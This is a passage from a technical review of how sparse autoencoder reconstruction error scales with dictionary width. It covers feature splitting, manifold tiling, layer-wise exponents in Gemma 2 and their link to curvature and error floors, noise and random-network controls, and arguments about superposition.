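Reconstruction latents include those produced when a wider autoencoder divides an old feature. Replacing a narrow autoencoder's latents with their counterparts from a wider one almost always reduced the number of active latents per input. In the discussion of an earlier post, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask (2024) describe a weekday latent at a width of 768 that split into latents for individual days at 49,152. Its direction was close to the average of the directions for the days. This kind of division soon ends because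 there are only seven days to separate.

Other latents in wide autoencoders combine several features. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their autoencoders, treating each direction as a data point. The second autoencoder had 2,304 latents, about four of them active per direction, and explained 55% of the variance. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others.

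A combination of known features adds nothing to $D(N)$, but it can pass the cosine test for a new feature. An equal sum of three perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 to each, below the threshold of 0.7. In the comparison of the two narrowest autoencoders, latents below the threshold usually reduced the error, so not many of them can have been mere combinations. Leask and colleagues expect combinations to be more common in wider autoencoders, which would make counts of novel latents less reliable there.

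### Searching for near-duplicate latents

If a single autoencoder finely tiles a low-dimensional manifold, neighbouring latents should point in almost the same direction. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* looks for such neighbours in Gemma Scope autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Decoder directions were closer to their nearest neighbours than random directions would be, but very few were near-duplicates. In some autoencoders, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.97.

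Michaud, Gorton and McGrath examined these latents in an autoencoder about 262,000 latents wide. Each one's nearest neighbour never activated across more than 250 million tokens, so the pairs were not dividing a manifold between them. Many of the latents that did activate responded to single digits or single letters. They have no explanation, but wonder whether the autoencoder began to tile a manifold during training and the sparsity penalty then stopped one latent of each pair from activating.

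The vision model Inception-v1 gave a different result. In an autoencoder with 7,680 latents and an L1 penalty, a meaningful fraction of latents had a very close neighbour. This could be tiling, but it could also be duplication, which an L1 penalty does little to discourage. Two identical latents that share an activation incur the same penalty as one latent with the full activation.

The result for Gemma Scope is good evidence against dense tiling of curves and circles, since 26 evenly spaced latents on a circle are enough to bring neighbours to a similarity of 0.97. The result is much weaker evidence about manifolds with more dimensions, because latents on them are farther apart. If 10,000 latents were spread evenly over a sphere in eight dimensions, the similarity between nearest neighbours would be only about 0.8. These manifolds are also more worrying, because their loss falls more slowly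 as latents are added.

Bhalla and colleagues found that decoder similarity also fails to identify latents that belong to the same manifold. They took the three most relevant latents for each of three manifolds in Llama-3.1 8B (colours, days and temperatures) and tested five measures of similarity on them. Measures based on which latents tend to fire together, or tend not to, separated the three groups, but cosine similarity between decoder directions did not.

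Their results also show that real autoencoders use more latents per manifold than necessary. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction of each manifold well after the latents outnumbered the dimensions the manifold occupies. In the manifold for years, some latents responded to the last digit and others to the decade. The experiment does not show whether the number of latents per manifold keeps growing with width, as the tiling regime requires.

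### How fast the number of features grows

None of these studies measures $D(N)$, but several of their counts can stand in for it. Bussmann and Leask built a hybrid from the 768 latents of their narrowest GPT-2 autoencoder and the novel latents of successively wider autoencoders. The hybrid had 1,425 latents after the second autoencoder and about 40,000 after the seventh, which itself had 49,152 latents.

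*ELROND* (2026) gives a cautionary example from an image-generating model. It counts the latents that ever fire in autoencoders trained on 50,000 gradients for the single concept "monster". The exponent in the last column below is the power of $N$ that matches the growth in each count.

| Count | Widths | Growth in width | Growth in count | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent directions, Gemini embeddings | 4,096 to 32,768 | 8 times | 5.3 times | 0.81 |
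| Persistent directions, Nemotron embeddings | 4,096 to 32,768 | 8 times | 4.5 times | 0.72 |
| Directions that match across seeds, Gemini embeddings | 4,096 to 32,768 | 8 times | 5.0 times | 0.77 |
| Latents in the stitched hybrid, GPT-2 small | 768 to 49,152 | 64 times | 52 times | 0.95 |
| Latents that ever fire, diffusion model | 2,048 to 65,536 | 32 times | 6.2 times | 0.52 |

Taken literally, the exponents for embeddings suggest the tiling regime. With $s = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0.18$, for instance, $D(N)$ would grow as $N^{0.79}$. Narrower autoencoders with $k = 128$ give similar exponents, 0.81 for Gemini and 0.79 for Nemotron. But the number of directions that a second training run reproduces grows just as slowly, so the slow growth may reflect unstable training, as would happen if rare latents had seen too few examples.

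Tiling could produce the same instability. Bhalla and colleagues argue that a manifold can be tiled equally well in many ways, so two training runs can learn different tilings. On a circle, however, the latents of two fine tilings would still match at a threshold of 0.7. Tiling can explain the unmatched latents only if the manifolds have many dimensions.

The diffusion model shows that slow growth can occur without tiling. Most of the latents added to its autoencoders were never used, and the widest autoencoder had more latents than training examples.

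The count for GPT-2 small grows almost in proportion to width. In the simulated example with $s = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, an autoencoder with 49,152 latents would contain only about 12,000 ordinary features. Finely tiling a circle could not make up the difference, because a circle has room for only seven directions if every pair must have a similarity below 0.7. A sphere in eight dimensions has room for at least 240, so many such spheres together could make up the difference.

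The hybrid probably overstates the number of features, since it keeps latents that the wider autoencoders may have dropped. A hybrid with 10,485 latents had 110 active per input, while an ordinary autoencoder with 12,288 latents had 44. This suggests that the hybrid's latents overlap in what they represent.

On balance, the evidence favours $D(N)$ growing roughly in proportion to $N$. This evidence is strongest for GPT-2 small at widths up to about 50,000. It is weaker for the embeddings, and no comparable count exists for the much wider autoencoders trained on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Proportional growth would mean that the width exponent reflects the frequencies and magnitudes of features rather than the geometry of manifolds.

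With a stricter threshold, fewer latents count as persistent and more count as novel. Bussmann and Leask say they chose 0.7 "somewhat arbitrarily", near the point where insertion stopped helping. For two Gemma Scope autoencoders, Leask and colleagues found this point near 0.4, so a threshold of 0.7 would have labelled many redundant latents as new. Peng and colleagues did not calibrate their threshold this way for embeddings. If the right threshold there is also lower, more latents persist than their main figures indicate.

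The theories describe growth in width at fixed $k$, but the main series for embeddings also raises $k$ fourfold. At a width of 4,096, 72% of the Gemini directions and 80% of the Nemotron directions still had a match when $k$ changed from 32 to 128. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* reports poorer agreement between autoencoders with different $k$. A comparison that changes both width and $k$ can therefore confuse their effects.

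A better estimate of $D(N)$ would count groups of latents instead of single ones. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) treats comparisons of single latents, groups and whole dictionaries as complementary. Bhalla and colleagues' method finds groups from how latents fire together, and it recovered the manifolds for temperature and colour in Llama-3.1 8B without labels. Applying it to autoencoders of many widths at the same $k$ could show whether the number of groups grows as fast as the number of latents or the groups get larger.

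## Manifold geometry and the exponent across the layers of Gemma 2

Each layer of a language model has its own activations and therefore its own width exponent. If the shape of the activations determines the exponent, measurements of that shape should predict how the exponent varies between layers. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher and colleagues tested this prediction on Google's Gemma 2 models, in the first study to compare exponents across all layers of a language model.

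### An exponent for every layer

The study uses 844 JumpReLU autoencoders from Gemma Scope, covering the residual stream at all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. Most layers have autoencoders of only two widths, about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the 2B model and about 16,000 and 131,000 for the 9B. Each width comes at several sparsity levels. Three layers of each model also have wider autoencoders.

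Two widths are too few to estimate a floor, so Zaher and colleagues fitted the GPT-4 formula without one:

$$\ln L = c_0 + c_1 \ln N + c_2 \ln k + c_3 \ln N \ln k, \qquad a(k) = -(c_1 + c_3 \ln k)$$

At a given $k$, the exponent is essentially the slope of the line between the two widths on a log-log plot. The results below are for $k = 50$. The exponent starts high near the input, falls to a minimum in the middle layers and peaks about five sixths of the way through the network.

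Google trained the wider of the two standard autoencoders on twice as many tokens as the narrower one, which was probably not enough. If the number of tokens needed grows as $N^{0.65}$, as it did for GPT-4, the wider autoencoder needed 2.5 times as many for the 2B model and 3.9 times as many for the 9B model. Undertraining raises the loss of the wider autoencoder and so lowers the measured exponent. At the first two layers of the 9B model, the wider autoencoder even had a higher loss than the narrower one.

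### Four measures of shape

To measure geometry, Zaher and colleagues treated 50,000 activation vectors per layer as points in space and examined each point's nearest neighbours. They measured reconstruction error on separate documents. The four measures are:

- Intrinsic dimension, estimated from the ratio of the distances to a point's second-nearest and nearest neighbours. The more dimensions there are, the closer this ratio tends to be to 1.
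- Multi-scale curvature, which fits a flat surface, the tangent plane, to the 30 nearest neighbours and another to the 200 nearest. It is the increase in the share of variance that lies outside the plane.
- Tangent variation, which measures how far the tangent plane turns between a point and its five nearest neighbours.
- Heterogeneity, the standard deviation of the dimension estimates among a point's 50 nearest neighbours.

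They then fitted a separate linear regression for each model to predict the exponent from the logarithms of these measures. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the exponent's variation between layers that the regression explains. For the held-out columns, the regression predicts each layer's exponent after being fitted only to the other layers.

| Predictor | 9B, $R^2$ | 9B, layer held out | 2B, $R^2$ | 2B, layer held out |
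|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Multi-scale curvature | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Tangent variation | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Heterogeneity | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| All four | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

More strongly curved layers have smaller exponents. Multi-scale curvature alone predicts the exponent about as well as all four measures combined, because the measures rise and fall together across layers. The two curvature measures are too closely correlated (0.98) to separate with this data.

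The relation also carries over from one model to the other. With curvature as the only predictor, a regression fitted to the 2B model explained 92% of the variation in the 9B model, and one fitted to the 9B model explained 97% of the variation in the 2B model. Zaher and colleagues call this "a transferable geometric law" in their conference abstract. That is a strong description, since the two models belong to the same family and Google trained their autoencoders with the same recipe.

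Geometry is less successful at predicting $c_3$, the coefficient that describes how the exponent changes with $k$. In the 9B model, curvature explains 66% of the variation in $c_3$ between layers, but only 35% when the regression predicts held-out layers.

### Geometry or depth?

Any property that changes smoothly through the network could correlate with the exponent. Neighbouring layers have almost the same exponent, so 42 layers provide much less information than 42 independent measurements, and the exponent of one held-out layer is easy to predict.

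Zaher and colleagues therefore ran a harder test. They divided the layers into four blocks of adjacent layers and predicted each block from the others, leaving out the layer on either side of it. They compared geometry with curves that depend only on a layer's depth. A negative $R^2$ means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

| Predictor | 2B, fitted to all layers | 2B, block held out | 9B, fitted to all layers | 9B, block held out |
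|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, cubic polynomial | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Depth, cubic spline | 0.99 | −1.16 | 0.99 | −0.86 |
| Multi-scale curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Dimension and curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

A curve based on depth describes the exponents very well when it is fitted to all the layers, but it fails on layers left out of the fit. Geometry still predicts the exponents of those layers. In another test, Zaher and colleagues shifted the sequence of exponents along the layers relative to the geometry. In both models, the exponents matched the geometry best at the true alignment.

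The block test gives geometry an advantage, however, because a depth curve has to extrapolate into the missing block, whereas the geometric measures come from the missing layers themselves. Any other property that tracks the exponent and can be measured layer by layer would have the same advantage. Geometry also failed to predict the variation that remained after fitting the spline to all layers, about 1% of the total. The study therefore shows that geometry predicts the exponent well, but the depth comparison can't show that geometry causes it.

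### How a floor lowers the measured exponent

A floor makes the slope of the total loss smaller than the true exponent, and the gap grows with the floor's share of the loss. Zaher and colleagues call this effect floor attenuation.

They could estimate the floor at the three layers of each model that have wider autoencoders. In the 2B model, the exponent fitted without a floor falls from 0.23 at the least curved of these layers to 0.12 at the most curved. With a floor, it stays between 0.38 and 0.40. The table shows how nearly equal exponents can produce different slopes. It uses the published exponents and the split of the loss that follows from them. The last row gives the slope of the total loss between the two widths. For the least curved layer, this slope is $\ln(100/72.7)/\ln 4 = 0.23$.

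| | Least curved layer | Most curved layer |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent with a floor | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Loss at 16,384 latents (reducible + floor) | 66.7 + 33.3 = 100 | 36.0 + 64.0 = 100 |
| Loss at 65,536 latents (reducible + floor) | 39.4 + 33.3 = 72.7 | 20.7 + 64.0 = 84.7 |
| Exponent without a floor | 0.23 | 0.12 |

Quadrupling the number of latents removes a little over 40% of the reducible loss at both layers. The more curved layer improves less overall because about two thirds of its loss is irreducible, compared with one third at the other layer.

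Zaher and colleagues conclude that curvature predicts the apparent exponent largely through the floor. This agrees with their experiment on 150 synthetic manifolds, where dimension mainly determined the slope, and curvature mainly determined the error left at the largest width. In the 9B model, the layer with the highest dimension has the lowest exponent when the fit includes a floor, as the synthetic results would suggest, but with only three layers this would happen by chance one time in three.

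The finding changes what we can conclude about the theories from the regressions. In the 2B model, the reducible loss barely varies, at least at these three layers, so a theory of it has little to explain. The floor does vary, but neither the frequency theory nor the allocation theory for manifolds predicts it.

### How reliable are the floors?

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) lists the widths available at each layer. Layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model have seven widths. The other four layers with a fitted floor have only three, the two standard widths and one of about a million latents. At a fixed $k$, a power law with a floor has three unknowns, so three widths leave no extra data to check the fit. Zaher and colleagues fit all values of $k$ together, which constrains the fit somewhat, but the floor at these four layers still depends heavily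 on the widest autoencoder.

That autoencoder is also the furthest from convergence. Google trained it on 16 billion tokens, but it would need about 60 billion under the GPT-4 rule. If its loss is too high, the curve flattens too early, and the fit overestimates both the floor and the exponent. The values of 0.38 to 0.40 may therefore be too high.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) provides other evidence for a floor in the Gemma Scope autoencoders. It splits their error into a linear part, which a linear function of the activation vector can predict, and a nonlinear remainder. In a token-by-token comparison, the linear part shrank as the autoencoders got wider, while the nonlinear part stayed mostly constant. But at the four layers with only three widths, the nonlinear part fell somewhat with width at a fixed $k$. The paper calls that result uncertain because those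 layers have so few autoencoders. Incomplete training could affect this evidence too, since these are the same autoencoders.

### Does curvature produce a floor?

Zaher and colleagues explain the floor by the same limit that mattered for their synthetic manifolds. A manifold of intrinsic dimension $d$ can curve in up to $d(d+1)/2$ directions, and $k$ active latents cannot span them all unless $d$ is small. The layers with fitted floors have an intrinsic dimension of about 15 to 26, which allows between 120 and 351 such directions. This is far more than 50 active latents can span, so some error remains.

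This argument explains why there is an error at a given width, but not why the error should stay constant as width grows. If a wider autoencoder tiles the manifold more finely, the squared error from curvature falls as $N^{-4/d}$. Going from 16,384 latents to a million would roughly halve this error for $d = 26$ and reduce it further for smaller $d$, so it would not look like a floor.

Unstructured noise, which Gao and colleagues suggested as the cause, fits the description better. When they trained autoencoders on pure Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions, the loss fell with an exponent of only 0.04. At that rate, the same increase in width removes 15% of the error. Zaher and colleagues treat noise as an extreme case of high intrinsic dimension and curvature as an additional cause. In their conclusion, they describe the "geometric wall" more cautiously, as an error that grows with curvature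 and falls only slowly as width increases over the range people can train.

The curvature measure may also respond to noise. It depends on the tangent plane's dimension, which is taken from the intrinsic-dimension estimate. Sharma and Kaplan found that this type of estimate is fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions and usually too low above that. Suppose the data are flat Gaussian noise in 100 dimensions and the estimate is 20. Among 30 random points, the best 20 directions leave out about 15% of the variance, because so few points can't spread over many more directions. Among 200 points, they leave out about 57%. The measure would then indicate strong curvature even though the data are flat.

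Tangent variation has a similar problem, because planes fitted to noise point in different directions at neighbouring points. This could help explain why the two curvature measures are almost identical across layers. The synthetic experiment does not rule out this problem, because Zaher and colleagues set the curvature directly rather than estimating it. Applying the four measures to artificial activations made of straight features plus noise would be a simple check.

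### Comparing Gemma with GPT-4

Zaher and colleagues compare their exponents with the 0.181 that Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4 at the same sparsity. The exponent is within about 0.03 of that value five sixths of the way through Gemma, the relative depth at which Gao and colleagues measured GPT-4. Zaher and colleagues see this as a possible similarity between the two architectures but note that the evidence comes from a single layer.

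The GPT-4 exponent describes only the reducible loss, while the Gemma exponent describes the whole loss. The GPT-4 formula also gives a slope for the whole loss, which is fairer to compare with the Gemma exponent.

| Type of exponent at $k = 50$ | GPT-4 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Without a floor | 0.10 (16,384 to 65,536 latents) | about 0.15 (five sixths of the way through) |
| With a floor | 0.18 | 0.38 to 0.40 (three layers of the 2B model) |

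In both comparisons, the loss falls faster with width for Gemma than for GPT-4. Zaher and colleagues explain why their exponent is slightly lower than GPT-4's, but in a like-for-like comparison it is higher. A higher exponent for Gemma is plausible, because Gao and colleagues found smaller exponents for larger language models within the GPT-4 family. However, the Gemma exponents fitted with a floor come from other depths, and the undertrained autoencoders may have made them too high.

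### Testing the predictions from dimension

At dimensions of 15 to 26, the tiling formulas $2/d$ and $4/d$ give the exponents in the first two rows:

| | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Predicted by $2/d$ | 0.08 to 0.13 |
| Predicted by $4/d$ | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Measured without a floor, 2B | 0.12 to 0.23 |
| Measured with a floor, 2B | 0.38 to 0.40 |

Most of the exponents fitted without a floor fall within the range predicted by $4/d$. This agreement is misleading because the floor, which the formula omits, causes most of the variation in those exponents between layers. The exponents fitted with a floor describe the reducible loss, and they are well above the predictions of both $2/d$ and $4/d$. Matching them would require a $d$ of about 5 with $2/d$ or about 10 with $4/d$.

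Sharma and Kaplan treat $4/d$ as a lower bound, so they would not count this as a refutation. Their experiments with independent manifolds also show why the measured dimension can be too large for the formula. With three manifolds of three dimensions each, the measured dimension was close to the total of nine, but the exponent matched a dimension of about three.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, the relevant dimension is that of a single feature, whereas Zaher and colleagues measured the dimension of all of a layer's activations together. When activations are sums of features, the dimensions of features that vary independently on the same token add up. A layer with a dimension of 20 could therefore contain many one-dimensional features and none with more than a few dimensions. The Gemma results do not test the allocation theory's tiling exponent,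 because nobody has measured the dimension of the individual features at these layers.

The measured dimension also depends on which activations go into the estimate. For GPT-2 small, Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 dimensions when each activation came from a different text, but only about seven when they all came from one passage. With $d = 90$, the $4/d$ formula would predict an exponent of 0.04.

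The regressions show that the exponent tends to fall as dimension or curvature rises. But their coefficients were fitted to the Gemma data, and no theory predicted their size, so the regressions don't settle the matter either.

### Could feature frequencies explain the same pattern?

In the one-latent theory, the exponent is $s - 1$, so layers with different feature frequencies would have different exponents whatever their geometry. Zaher and colleagues did not measure frequencies. If the exponents fitted without a floor are right, $s$ would range from 1.12 to 1.23 across the three layers of the 2B model. With a floor, $s$ would be about 1.39 at all three. The fit with a floor is simpler for the frequency theory, since features could follow the same frequency law throughout the network while the amount of noise or curvature changes.

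The number of features active on each token could also link geometry to the floor. Suppose one layer represents 40 features per token and another represents 120, all varying independently in strength. The second layer would have a higher intrinsic dimension, and an autoencoder with 50 active latents would have to leave out more of that layer's features, however wide the autoencoder was. The dimension and the floor would rise together even if every feature were a straight line.

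There is some indirect evidence that features in early layers differ from later ones and mostly represent individual tokens. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that in the first few layers of the 9B model, the current token predicted the size of the autoencoder's error better than the activation vector did. A vocabulary is finite, and the one-latent theory predicts that the loss curve steepens as the autoencoder nears the end of a finite list of features. This could contribute to the high exponents near the input independently of curvature, although nobody has tested this.

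Published frequency measurements cover too few layers of Gemma 2 to show how frequency relates to the exponent across layers. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath measured firing-rate slopes for only a few Gemma Scope autoencoders, and Lieberum and colleagues published firing-rate histograms for only one layer of the 9B model.

The autoencoders needed for a better test are already public. Researchers could sort the latents at each of the 68 layers by average squared activation, measure how quickly this average falls with rank, and add that slope to the regressions as a fifth predictor. The slope depends partly on how an autoencoder was trained, but Google used nearly the same recipe at every layer, so differences between layers should be more reliable than the absolute values. Frequency would be the better explanation if curvature no longer helped to predict held-out blocks once the regression included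 the slope. Otherwise, the frequency theory would need something more to explain the differences between layers.

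## Whether the exponent describes the model, its data or the autoencoder

A width exponent is evidence about a language model's features only if those features determine it. It could also come from the way the autoencoder selects its latents, the size of the language model, noise in the activations or the statistics of the text. Researchers have varied all four, although few of these experiments produced exponents.

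### The activation function

The theories derive the exponent from properties of the activations, so two kinds of autoencoder trained on the same activations should have the same exponent. Gao and colleagues found instead that, with 128 active latents per input, the error of TopK autoencoders fell more steeply with width than that of ReLU autoencoders. They interpolated the ReLU results to match this sparsity.

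The L1 penalty may explain the difference, because it shrinks activations and the resulting error remains however wide the autoencoder is. If this error made up a third of the ReLU autoencoder's loss, a true exponent of 0.22 would appear as a slope of 0.15. Dead latents may also contribute. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest autoencoder with countermeasures.

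The TopK curve is therefore the better one to compare with theory, which concerns the lowest loss that $N$ latents can reach. Zaher and colleagues suggest that the activation function could also explain part of the difference between their Gemma exponents and GPT-4's. This is a guess, because the Gemma autoencoders use JumpReLU, which Gao and colleagues did not include in this test.

Korznikov and colleagues asked how much of an autoencoder's performance depends on learning the right directions at all. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and restricted some of them to random directions. With about 160 active latents, the JumpReLU versions gave these results:

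| Restriction | Explained variance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| Decoder directions stay within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of their random starting values | 0.79 |
| Encoder keeps its random starting directions | 0.60 |
| Decoder keeps its random starting directions | 0.58 |

A completely random decoder explains more than half of the variance, so much of an autoencoder's performance doesn't depend on learning the features. But the experiment used only one width, and a random dictionary could have a much flatter scaling curve than a trained one. Repeating the experiment at several widths would show how much of the slope depends on learned directions.

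### Larger language models

Gao and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup but differ in size. With 32 active latents, larger models needed wider autoencoders to reach the same error, and their exponents were smaller.

The one-latent theory can explain why the exponent falls in larger models if those models have learned more of the same list of features. With $s = 1.18$ and 131,072 latents, the slope is 0.33 for a list of 10 million features and 0.22 for a list of one billion. However, a finite list would make the curves steepen, and measured curves do not. The exponent would also fall if $s$ were smaller in larger models, but the theory gives no reason to expect that.

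In the tiling regime, the exponent is $\beta$, which falls as manifolds gain dimensions. For larger models to have a lower exponent, they would need to represent the same properties with more degrees of freedom, which is possible, but nobody has measured it. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* acknowledges that neither the frequencies of real features nor the geometry of real manifolds is known, so neither regime yields a numerical prediction.

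A simpler possibility is that larger models represent more features on each token, so a limit of $k = 32$ active latents flattens their curves more. Feature hierarchies would have the same effect if larger models added finer levels whose strengths varied independently. Researchers could test this explanation by increasing $k$ with the size of the language model. If the exponents then agreed, the original difference would have come from using the same $k$ for every model.

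### Noise and the spectrum of structure

Gao and colleagues' autoencoders had a scaling exponent of 0.04 even on Gaussian noise, which contains no features. The exponent was about 0.26 on GPT-2 small's activations, which have about as many dimensions as the noise.

The reason noise has any exponent at all is that more latents provide more combinations to choose from. With $k$ of $N$ latents active, the number of combinations grows roughly as $N^k$, and each combination spans a flat $k$-dimensional subspace. The probability that a random vector in $d$ dimensions lies within a small distance $\epsilon$ of one such subspace is roughly proportional to $\epsilon^{d-k}$. For a typical vector to have at least one subspace within $\epsilon$, $N^k \epsilon^{d-k}$ must stay roughly constant as $N$ grows. The squared error is then

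$$\epsilon^2 \propto N^{-2k/(d-k)}$$

For $k = 32$ and $d = 768$, as in the experiment, this gives an exponent of 0.087. The calculation assumes an encoder that finds the best combination of latents for every input. A real encoder chooses its latents in a single pass, which probably explains why the measured exponent is about half as large.

This exponent rises with $k$ and falls with $d$, even though the data contain no features. Language-model exponents also rise with $k$ and fall with model size, and larger models usually have more dimensions. Noise alone would therefore reproduce the direction of both trends, but not the size of the effect of $k$. In 768 dimensions, the formula gives an exponent more than four times as large at $k = 128$ as at $k = 32$, whereas GPT-4's rises only from 0.16 to 0.22.

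The gap between 0.04 and 0.26 is also weaker evidence for features than it looks, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others and so effectively have fewer dimensions than the noise. If the noise filled only 300 dimensions, the formula would give 0.24 at $k = 32$. A fairer control would use Gaussian noise with the same variances and correlations as the activations. Features would then be needed to explain only the part of the exponent above the value for this noise.

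Gao and colleagues suggest that activations contain a spectrum of components, with smaller exponents for the less structured ones. If so, the total loss is a sum of power laws, and its slope is the average of their exponents, weighted by each component's share of the remaining loss.

The example below has only two components, with exponents of 0.40 and 0.04, which contribute equally to the loss at the smallest width.

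| Width | Structured part | Noise | Total | Slope of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.22 |
| 131,072 | 0.218 | 0.460 | 0.678 | 0.16 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.095 | 0.423 | 0.518 | 0.11 |

A power law with a floor passes exactly through these three totals, with an exponent of 0.34 and a floor of 0.36. But the structured part of the data has an exponent of 0.40, and there is no floor. If activations do contain such a spectrum, applying $a = s - 1$ to the fitted exponent would give the wrong $s$, even if the theory were right for the structured part.

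### Random networks and word frequencies

The exponent may also come from the text itself. Word frequencies follow a power law whether or not a network has learned anything, so autoencoders trained on the activations of an untrained language model make a useful comparison.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares TopK autoencoders trained on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with autoencoders trained on versions of the same models with random weights. In many settings, the autoencoders reconstructed the random networks' activations about as well as those of the trained networks. Reconstruction was often far worse in a control that kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise at every occurrence. Consistent embeddings for recurring tokens thus seem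 to provide much of the structure that autoencoders exploit.

The latents for random networks mostly fired on one token or a few, while latents in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens, as you would expect of more abstract features. Autoencoders with similar reconstruction quality can therefore learn very different features, and the same could be true of autoencoders with similar scaling exponents.

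Word frequencies alone probably cannot produce the measured power law, because a vocabulary has too few tokens. Suppose activations depended only on the current token, with one direction for each of about 50,000 tokens and $s = 1$. The autoencoders for the 160-million-parameter Pythia model ranged from 12,288 to 98,304 latents. In the one-latent theory, the unexplained variance would fall from 12% at 12,288 latents to almost nothing at 49,152. But Heap and colleagues describe their metrics as stable over this range, for both trained and random networks.

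With $s = 1$, an exponent of 0.18 at 131,072 latents requires a list of about 34 million items, which is longer than any vocabulary but could be a list of phrases. Even a random network mixes information from earlier tokens into each activation vector, so the frequencies of word combinations might produce a curve like the measured one without any learned features.

Random networks may add some structure. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues passed sparse mixtures of known features and Gaussian noise separately through a random two-layer network. The mixtures were much easier than the noise to reconstruct from a few latents before passing through the network, but the difference was small afterwards.

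Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders of several widths on both trained and untrained networks, but did not fit width exponents. If the exponents were equal, the curve would mainly describe the text and the architecture. A clearly different exponent for the trained network would be the first direct evidence that learning affects the exponent.

### Katta's argument from scaling laws

If none of the theories fits the curve, their shared idea of what a feature is could be wrong. *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* (Katta, 2024) argues that two common assumptions about features cannot both be true. The first is that sparse features, each represented linearly within a layer, fully account for what a network represents. The second is that features are universal, so that two models with the same training data and equal performance learn identical features.

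The argument starts from OpenAI's 2020 scaling study, which found that a language model's loss depends mainly on its number of parameters and very little on its shape. Katta compares two models, one with half as many dimensions per layer but four times as many layers. They have about the same number of parameters, because that number is roughly proportional to the square of the dimensions per layer times the number of layers.

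| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions per layer | $m$ | $2m$ |
| Layers | $\ell$ | $\ell/4$ |
| Parameters | $m^2\ell$ | $m^2\ell$ |
| Total features, if universal | $F$ | $F$ |
| Features per layer | $F/\ell$ | $4F/\ell$ |
| Features per dimension | $F/(m\ell)$ | $2F/(m\ell)$ |

Model B has to pack twice as many features into each dimension. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, limits this packing. If each feature is present with probability $p$, a layer can hold at most $1/(p \ln(1/p))$ features per dimension, up to a constant factor. Katta infers that Model B's features must be rarer. But how often a feature occurs depends on the text, which is the same for both models, so one of the assumptions must be wrong.

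The limit matters only if models are close to it. It is about 22 features per dimension when each feature is present on 1% of inputs, and about 8,700 when each is present on one input in 100,000. If Model A is well below the limit, Model B can hold twice as many features per dimension without any of them having to be rarer.

Katta also divides the features among the layers, as if each feature belonged to only one. But many features persist in the residual stream across several layers. In the extreme case where every layer holds all $F$ features, Model A has $F/m$ features per dimension and Model B only $F/(2m)$. Model A is then under more pressure, which reverses the conclusion.

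Models of different shapes also don't perform exactly equally. In OpenAI's study, a model with 6 layers and 4,288 dimensions had a loss within 3% of that of a model with 48 layers and 1,600 dimensions. Given the study's parameter exponent of 0.076, reducing loss by 3% takes about 1.5 times as many parameters. Two such models could easily have learned different rare features. Liu and colleagues question the starting point more directly, since they find that the loss of open language models is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions.

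Katta sees a mismatch between a model's capacity to compute, which depends on its parameters, and its capacity to represent features, which depends on its neurons. One way to resolve this is to accept that the two capacities differ. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves lower bounds on the parameters a network needs to compute features in superposition. According to *Compressed Computation* (2025), this result establishes an exponential gap between the number of features an activation vector can store and the number of computations a network of the same size can perform. A network would then reach its limit on computation long before its limit on storage, and both of Katta's assumptions could hold.

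Katta suggests a form of compression in which the number of features grows with the square of the number of dimensions, and also suggests that features are spread over several layers, but develops neither idea into a full theory. The note relies on scaling laws for language models, not autoencoder measurements. Researchers could test it with autoencoders by training two language models of different shapes to the same loss on the same text, then comparing the features and exponents of autoencoders trained on them. Matching features would support universality, while few matches would count against it if each model's dictionary were reproducible.

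### Neurons as the units

A more radical objection is that autoencoders are the wrong place to look for units. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay published in October 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that a network's own neurons are its legible parts. If so, an autoencoder is a second model that researchers study instead of the network. Its width exponent would describe how well it approximates the network, and a misfit would be unsurprising.

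Researchers turned to superposition partly because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, in the vision model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes most such cases in InceptionV1 to flaws in its architecture and weak analysis tools. Improving the architecture without changing the model's size or training data raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in its last layer from almost none to 99% to 100%. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts and did not combine unrelated ones.

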